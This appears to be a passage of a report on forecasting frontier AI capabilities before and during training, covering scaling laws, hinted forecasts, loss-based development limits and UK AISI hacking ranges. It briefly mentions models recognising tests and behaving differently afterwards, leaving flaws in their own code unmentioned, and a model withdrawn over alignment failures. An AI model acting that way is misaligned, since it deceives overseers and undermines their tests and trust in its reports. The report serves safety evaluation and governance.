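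With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, the researchers could see no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 combinations, a law was clearly visible but predicted larger models poorly, and the researchers needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune, because only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

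A poorly tuned series of small models could bias a forecast in either direction. The improvement with size looks too steep if the smallest models do worse than they should, and too flat if the settings suit the small models better than the larger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* also warns that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, even from well-tuned runs.

These experiments predict loss, not task scores. When small models score zero on a task, the experiments can help a forecaster predict a larger model's loss, but the forecaster still has to know how well a model with that loss would do on the task. The researchers assume that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss.

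### Learning from other models' training curves

Another approach is to replace the formula with a neural network. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network on 144 pretraining runs and their checkpoints' scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the scores for the remaining 80%.

The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for older laws that map loss to score with an S-shaped curve. The comparison favored the older laws, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not have. The older laws' error was about four times as large on model families they had not been fitted to as on repeat runs of familiar models. The network was more accurate partly because it used the probabilities of individual tokens, which can differ between models with the same average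 loss.

The network looks accurate partly because scores on many of these tasks hardly vary. A forecaster who always guessed the average score from the training runs would have been off by 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the network, and by 7.0 points on BoolQ, compared with 5.3.

The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Such ranges are useful for grading because a developer needs to know how likely the model is to be more capable than expected.

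The method needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it can't grade the run before it starts. It would suit a hold point, where it could forecast scores over a fivefold increase in compute. If a model had scored zero on a task up to that point, the network could still use the token probabilities and what it had learned from other tasks. But its average error on ordinary benchmarks doesn't show how well it would predict a late jump from zero.

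Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead studied thousands of finished models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. This score comes close to the upper limit that a bounding analysis needs. At 10²⁴ operations, it was an estimated 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science.

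Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a limit fitted to one period's models still held for models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit because post-training had improved.

Even a two-point miss is large when grading safety. If 96% of models stay below the limit instead of 98%, twice as many exceed it as intended, and these are the most important models to catch. The test also covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so it shows that the limit was stable over time for some skills, but not whether it would hold for a run larger than any before it. If every existing model scores zero on a task, the limit is also zero and can't be used to predict when it will rise.

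### Tasks on which small models score nothing

When every small model in a series scores zero on a test of a skill, the skill might appear in slightly larger models or might never appear. Researchers have tried three ways to distinguish these cases, each of which gives the small models some help or uses a more sensitive measure than the score.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, helped the models by training them on the task. They found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier still. They described a model's score as

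score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is its pretraining loss, B the score from guessing and A the rate of improvement once the skill appears. E is the loss at which it appears. Snell and colleagues measured how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. That gave them the loss at which a model should acquire the skill without any fine-tuning.

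Snell and colleagues fitted this relation to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that still scored near chance, then checked it against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they measured the probability of the right answer, which counts against the view that such jumps come only from all-or-nothing scoring.

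They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. This standard is loose in terms of compute. On an illustrative loss curve that follows the basic scaling law with E = 1.7 and b = 0.15, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 4.4 times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error was as large as the gap it was meant to predict across, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

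The method also predicts only when a skill will appear, not how good the model will be after that. Snell and colleagues applied it to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that all the Llama 2 models almost always failed. The method predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained the larger model needed to check this.

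Another way is to give the model an expert's correct solution and measure how well it predicts each step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, developed 80 such measures. One is how often the model's top choice for the next token matches the expert's, giving extra weight to rare tokens. A model that can't solve a problem may still get better at predicting the crucial steps of the solution, so these measures can change while the score stays at zero.

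A combination of the measures ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the order was exactly right. The correlation for loss on general text was 0.36. Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints to forecast scores over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous. To turn one of these measures into a success rate, a forecaster needs some models that succeed at least occasionally.

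### Forecasts from hinted tests

The most accurate long-range forecast so far also relied on giving the model part of the answer. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of a worked solution, then asked them to finish the problem. In some tests they cut the solution off partway, and in others they hid some of its words. In a third version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token choice.

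The method works because more help has much the same effect as more compute. Without the floor and ceiling that the researchers also fitted, their law is

success = σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃)

where σ is the standard S-shaped function, C is compute, log is the base-10 logarithm and H is the amount of help. Suppose that β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −8:

| Compute | No help | Half the help | Full help |
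|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 73% | 98% |

On a test of 200 problems, the two smallest models would probably both score zero without help, so a forecaster would have nothing to extrapolate from. With help, they score 12% and 50%, which is enough to measure how fast the skill improves with compute. The forecaster can then remove the effect of the help and predict that the largest model will succeed 12% of the time without it.

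Van Adrichem and colleagues used the version with a stronger model to forecast GSM8K scores for Delphi, a series of pretrained models made for scaling experiments. They fitted the law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and predicted the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. When the fit included models trained with a tenth of the target's compute, the prediction was still 12 points too low.

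The result also held for some post-trained models. An ordinary curve fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve almost every problem on a mathematics competition test. That version solved 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

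The main comparison leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, since an ordinary forecast of zero would have been right. Those cases would show how often hinting raises false alarms, which matters to a developer who might pause a run because of one. The method also needs a correct solution to each problem. For hacking, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first half of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they did not test the method on this or any other safety task.

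### When identical runs turn out differently

A developer usually has only one model at each size, and assumes that any run of that size would score the same. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by repeating runs and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

Researchers trained small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. With only one run at each size, performance might have appeared to jump suddenly or improve steadily, depending on the seeds.

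The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that jumps are only an effect of the metric. The results also don't fit a fixed threshold, because some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs by resetting the top of Qwen2.5 models and training them further on news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while the versions of a model three times larger all scored around chance or above. This is limited evidence about frontier models because the failing versions had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a much simpler skill than the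 subject knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found related behaviour in ordinary pretraining. In Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, abilities appeared suddenly and at random times during training, as a model learned the attention patterns required for the task. The point at which one run acquires a skill may therefore be a poor predictor of when another run will, even at the same size.

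The split makes a single expected score misleading for a developer. Suppose that a planned run has a 20% chance of producing a model that learns an attack, and that such a model succeeds 90% of the time. The expected score is 18%. If the danger level is 30%, that average looks safe, even though one run in five would score far above the danger level and the rest would score close to zero. The forecast has to give both the chance that the model learns the skill and how well it would perform if it did.

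Small runs can give false reassurance in the same way. If each has a 20% chance of producing the skill, a developer who trains only one will miss it 80% of the time. The chance that every run fails to produce it is still 51% with three runs and 11% with ten. The large run may also be more likely to produce the skill than any of the small ones.

Repeating the small runs improves forecasts even when nobody is looking for a split. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted forecasts for Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points when they used several seeds for most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only the original seeds. But the developer will train the large model only once, and must test that model to find out which group it ended up in, because extra small runs can't show this.

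### Whether gains from RL follow a curve

So far, all the formulas fitted to amounts of compute describe pretraining or compare finished models of different sizes. A grader also needs to know how much capability RL will add.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of this question, with more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that scores during a stable RL run follow an S-shaped curve:

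R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores followed the forecast closely.

This is good evidence that RL can be predictable, but over only a doubling of compute and from a point well into the run. Early results reveal much less about the ceiling. In this hypothetical example, both runs start at 20% and B is 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain at 10 units of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 80% and reaches half its gain at 20:

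| RL compute | Run with a ceiling of 50% | Run with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 100 | 47% | 70% |

No realistic test could tell the runs apart after one unit of compute, but a hundred units later they differ by 23 points. A developer therefore has to wait until the curve starts to bend, or rely on earlier runs with the same method. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the method affect only how quickly a run approaches its ceiling, while others change the ceiling. If a change affects the ceiling, a forecast based on the old method could be wrong even if the new run starts the same way.

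The curve also describes success only on problems similar to those the model practised on. RL on programming tasks may make a model better at hacking too, but a curve of its programming scores doesn't show how much better. The developer would have to run separate hacking tests on checkpoints and fit a curve to the results.

Later work on finished models gives a rough idea of how much post-training matters for different skills. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the upper limit on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast from pretraining alone may therefore be adequate for a model's knowledge of biology but much too low for long chains of reasoning. However, their data combine results from developers who used many kinds of post-training, so they don't show how a score rises as one developer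 adds more RL.

### What a grader could use

How far ahead a developer can predict results depends mainly on whether small models already succeed sometimes and, if they don't, on whether someone can supply a solution.

| What the developer has | Furthest successful test | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models well above guessing, same recipe | 6.7 times the compute | 2 points on average | Krajewski and colleagues |
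| The first fifth of the run itself | 5 times | 2 points on average | Hu and colleagues |
| Small models near zero, data for fine-tuning | 2 to 4 times | Onset within 0.1 of the true loss | Snell and colleagues |
| Small models near zero, worked solutions, several seeds | 1,000 times, on one mathematics test | 3 points | van Adrichem and colleagues |

Most of these distances are closer to the gap between two hold points than to the gap between a small experiment and a frontier run. For a planned run of 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with 6.7 times less compute would still use about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer would not train such a model just to make a forecast, but may have one left from the previous generation. If the thousandfold result also held for larger models and other kinds of task, a model trained with 10²³ operations would be enough.

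An error of two to four points is small enough for grading when the forecast is well away from a boundary. If the strictest controls apply above 5% success, a forecast of 60% is enough to assign the grade, but a forecast of 3% is not. Early warnings are likely to involve forecasts in that lower range because warning levels have to be low. Most published figures are also averages, which include forecasts that were too high. To set a margin, a grader needs to know how often forecasts for that kind of task are too low, and by how much.

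The benchmarks in these tests are mostly exams, mathematics and short programming problems, whose answers a program can check in seconds. Realistic hacking tests are much more expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of a single attempt on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network at $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. Smaller models would cost less, but a forecast that uses hints needs many attempts at several levels of help, on several sizes of model and with more than one seed. A forecaster can't apply either method to an attack that nobody has yet carried out, because there is no solution to use as a hint and there are no examples for fine-tuning.

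## Whether a forecast of loss tells developers which dangers to expect

Developers can forecast loss over a longer range than most test scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If every dangerous ability appeared at a known level of loss, a developer could forecast a run's final loss and look up the dangers that came with it. Some abilities seem to appear at a particular loss, but researchers have usually found that level by training a model past it.

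### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. They used the same 12 tests for every model, ranging from reading comprehension to school mathematics.

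When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of every size fell on roughly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly, provided the two had the same loss.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. These four were the exam questions in MMLU, the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese test of each kind. Du and colleagues describe such an ability as

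score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, f rises as the loss falls, and a score of 0 means guessing.

The threshold remained under metrics that don't just mark exam answers right or wrong. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but it didn't fall below 0.75 until the models reached the threshold. A model scores 0.75 if it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, so it can improve to that level just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. This is evidence against the view of Schaeffer and colleagues that jumps come from the choice of metric, at least for these exams.

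A forecaster would have trouble using this result, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four of the difficult tests. Someone with only those models could have fitted a scaling law and correctly predicted that a larger run would reach a loss of 2.2, but would have had no reason to think 2.2 was important. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such abilities merely by extrapolating the scores of models with higher losses. Fine-tuning small models, as Snell and colleagues did later that year, can sometimes locate a threshold in advance, but only for a skill that already has a test and training examples.

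The 2.2 figure also applies only to this group's data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different data are not directly comparable and that larger models may not have any further thresholds. They add that training on written instructions can improve performance on MMLU and GSM8K, so a threshold measured on pretrained models may be wrong for finished ones.

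### OpenAI's published losses

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument about much larger models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. OpenAI measures its progress in pretraining mainly by log-perplexity, another name for loss, on text kept out of the training data. That text is now a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki published the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, even though this shows competitors where the company stands.

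The second column below converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct tokens, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
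| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, and that solutions then came one after another. A mathematician could not have predicted this from the fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76.

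Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A developer planning a run in that range is therefore warned that something new may appear, but can't tell whether it will be a skill in biology or persuasion, or something harmless. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

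The evidence for a link between loss and ability is also weaker here than in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Their models differed mainly in size and amount of training, and the team could check that models with the same loss got the same scores. OpenAI's models differ in many other ways, including their post-training, and Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but questions how much one caused the other, since nearly everything about AI models improves over time.

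### Limits on development based on loss

Pachocki sees uncertainty about which abilities will come next as a reason to slow down. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would have a concrete milestone that developers had to reach before going further, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models through their written reasoning.

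The milestone concerns monitoring because he expects oversight to get harder as loss falls. He predicts that the main ways of auditing a model's alignment will become less effective, and that models will more often recognise when they are being trained or tested. He also thinks AI could rapidly advance pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring will keep up. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

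On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, put the idea into a broader proposal with two principles:

- There should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits can rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve.
- Before passing each capability threshold, developers should have to demonstrate that they have sufficient safeguards.

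Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. They want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

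A limit on loss is practical for grading because the developer can forecast before the run whether it will cross the limit, and can stop pretraining early if the loss falls faster than expected. Unlike a compute threshold, the limit also accounts for better data and algorithms. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff in October that the company's pretrained model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he is right, a compute threshold could put two models of similar strength in different grades.

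Deciding where to put the limit is harder. If a dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.73, a limit of 0.70 comes too late, and nobody can say in advance that the ability will appear at 0.73. The cautious choice is to set the limit near the lowest loss that any well-tested model has reached, then lower it in small steps, with new tests after each one. A loss limit used this way determines when training pauses for testing, and the developer learns about new dangers from the tests.

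Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural basis for limits. Dario Amodei also sees it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to block training or deployment. Altman and Brockman's essay leaves open who would check that companies keep to the limits and what would happen if one did not.

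### Comparing losses between companies

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity himself:

- Developers use different training data and test texts, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
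- Text is never completely predictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The tokenizer alone can change a model's loss per token a great deal. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. On Pachocki's scale, this difference of 0.20 is almost as large as the distance from GPT-3.5 to the model behind the mathematical results. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction. A simpler one is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which gives both models the same result.

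Microsoft avoided the problem. The day after Pachocki's essay appeared, Suleyman announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its text. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies would need new test texts and a measure based on bytes.

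Developers can measure a model's loss before they have a finished model to test for dangerous skills, as Microsoft could with its model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 processors and that Microsoft was still post-training the model in mid-October.

Uncertainty about the lowest possible loss makes it harder to tell how close the next range is. The following example uses the basic scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, calculated earlier from the Chinchilla study. OpenAI's exponent on its own code may differ.

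| Lowest possible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 8 times as much |
| 0.6 | 46 times as much |

A developer planning a run with ten times the effective compute would pass 0.69 in the first two cases and fall well short in the third. The developer can estimate the lowest possible loss from its own smaller runs, but outsiders with only the published figures cannot do this reliably. Pachocki adds that progress will look slower near the bottom of the scale, where smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in ability. Spacing hold points at equal steps in loss would therefore work poorly.

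Even the shape of the published curve is open to question. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it used little test text. If Ord is right, a forecaster who extends the recent slope will expect the next range too soon.

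### Abilities that loss misses

A model's average loss over many tokens can improve while the model gets worse at the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a program has 99 routine tokens and one that determines whether it works. A model that gives each correct routine token a probability of 50% and the decisive one 60% has a loss of 0.69. Another model gives them 55% and 10%, for a loss of 0.61. It looks better but will usually write a program that fails. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind make the related argument that low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate.

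The choice of text matters for the same reason. How well a model predicts OpenAI's code is obviously related to programming and probably to hacking, but it is a much less direct measure of whether the model can help someone grow a virus or manipulate a voter. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because they had been trained on so little code that their loss on code would be a poor guide to their general ability. A developer concerned about biology could also measure loss on biological texts, but would still have to find out which loss corresponded to a dangerous skill.

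Post-training is a larger omission, and probably accounts for most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose losses hardly differ. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe gains during part of that period, from the start of 2025 to October. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from about 10% to 25%. They attribute these gains to training models to reason, and write that they came mostly without larger training runs.

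Pachocki can partly defend loss as a measure despite such gains, because he describes post-training as bringing out abilities that a model has already learned in pretraining. On that view, GPT-4's base model could already reason to some extent in 2023, but developers took time to learn how to use that ability. Loss would then indicate what a model might eventually do with better methods. That would make loss more useful for deciding how well to protect a model from theft, because a thief could keep improving a stolen copy for years. But a grader would have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, and the published losses don't show how much to allow.

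Loss may be a better guide when the change is in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and made a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Over that period, developers could at least have learned from a forecast of loss that much stronger models were coming.

### Hacking as a test of the forecasts

Hacking is a good test of whether anyone can forecast a danger, because researchers have measured it directly for several years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a time horizon for hacking tasks, like the one METR estimates for software tasks. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave an estimate that this horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*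 explains that by February 2026 the institute had reduced its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Task length grows by a factor of 1.7 over six months if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months. The new models exceeded even the faster rate, a few months after AISI had estimated it. A developer who had used either figure to grade a run that finished that spring could have set the grade too low. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

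The tasks were also becoming too easy to support a forecast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable figure, because the calculation requires tasks that models sometimes fail.

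AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the ranges that AISI was then using:

| Range | Steps in the attack | Mythos Preview's successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a corporate network | 32 | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 7 | 3 of 10 attempts |

The longer attack was easier. If the steps within each attack were equally hard and independent, Mythos Preview would have completed about 98% of the steps it tried in the longer attack and 84% in the shorter one. A forecaster who used a model's per-step success rate on one network to predict its success on another could therefore be badly wrong about the whole attack. Ten attempts are also few enough for luck to affect the results.

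AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it, and that the institute admitted the speed of progress had caught it off guard.

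Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy range every time, while the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

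Several features of the test helped the models. No human defenders watched the network, AISI had switched off one Windows protection, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI still regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do, partly because bigger budgets or human help could improve the results.

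These results fit Pachocki's account of cyber abilities appearing below 0.8. Suleyman's comparison puts the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol close to 0.82, just above that threshold. But the models that solved Zero Energy may also have had better post-training, and nobody had published a prediction that a model below 0.8 could break into such a network. Mythos Preview can't be used to test the idea because Anthropic has not released its losses. Anthropic judged that model too capable for public release in April, citing its computer security skills, according to News Anyway's *Microsoft AI Reasoning Model MAI-Thinking-1 Arrives at Build 2026* (2026).

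On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model. The August statement was right and allowed the company to strengthen its controls 25 days before the final decision. But OpenAI had already built the model by then, so the statement is only weak evidence that the company could have given Astra the same grade before training began.

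Forecasters had foreseen the kind of danger. OpenAI, AISI and many others had been watching models' hacking skills for years and expected them to improve. The forecasts were wrong about how fast the skills would improve and which defences models would be able to defeat. A developer didn't need an accurate forecast to know that a large run should have strong protection against hacking, but did need one to decide whether a particular sandbox would hold.

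### Deception and other tendencies

A forecast of loss is least informative about how a model will tend to use its abilities, because developers can change those tendencies in post-training without repeating pretraining. A more capable model may be better behaved than the one before it. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on two programming benchmarks and had substantially lower rates of misalignment. In the company's tests, it was also about a quarter as likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, News Anyway reports. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over alignment failures, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188*.

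The same pretrained model can also pose different dangers to the public. News Anyway describes Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Their pretraining loss must be the same, so it can't explain the difference in what users can get from them.

Pachocki does expect one tendency, recognising tests, to become more common as loss falls. If it does, some models may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. A developer could then use a loss forecast to judge when to stop relying on its current deception tests, though the forecast would not show whether the model was deceptive.

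## Whether a test at a hold point shows what the model can do

A developer who can't forecast which dangers a run will bring has to look for them in the checkpoints. But a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions and has no tools. If testers examine it as it stands, the run will probably look safer than it is.

### Finishing a copy of the model

To find out what the run could produce if it ended today, testers have to finish a copy of the checkpoint:

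1. They copy the checkpoint, so that the original run can continue or wait.
2. They complete the learning-rate schedule on the copy, which means training it a little longer with smaller and smaller updates.
3. They give the copy some post-training.
4. They connect it to the tools that a user or attacker would have.
5. They run the tests.

The second step matters because developers usually make large updates for most of a run and shrink them towards the end. The model learns quickly from large updates, but they keep its parameters from settling. When the updates shrink, the loss usually drops, and a checkpoint saved before then doesn't reflect that improvement. The size of the drop depends on the schedule and the data. A developer can measure it by finishing several checkpoints from an earlier run.

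Zhang and colleagues found that post-training raises scores slightly on tests of knowledge and greatly on tests of mathematics. Before post-training, models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than models trained with less, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Their data compare different models, not checkpoints of one run, but they are a reason to doubt that raw checkpoint scores reliably show even whether a model is improving.

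Testers also need a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, since a refusal looks like a lack of skill. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version as well as the final one.

Even a finished copy can understate what the final model can do, because testers can give it only a little RL and the real run may include much more. Tools add more uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later.

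### How long the tests take

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, with rough times for two of them:

| Assessment | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model with an already tested one, mostly on automated benchmarks | Days |
| Bottleneck | Test for a skill whose absence, in experts' view, stops most attackers | A few days to two weeks |
| Threat simulation | Act out much of an attack, for example with novices who do or don't have the model's help | Longer, and perhaps impractical for every model |

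The clock starts when testers receive the model they are going to test, so the time needed to finish the copy comes on top.

Whether two weeks is too long depends on how far into the run the test starts. If a run uses compute at a steady rate, a test that starts on day t and takes d days lets compute grow by a factor of (t + d)/t before the result arrives. Anthropic's 2023 policy left room for a factor of 1.5 under the buffer condition, so a test could start without a pause only once t was at least 2d:

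| Length of test | Earliest start without a pause |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 6 |
| 7 days | Day 14 |
| 14 days | Day 28 |

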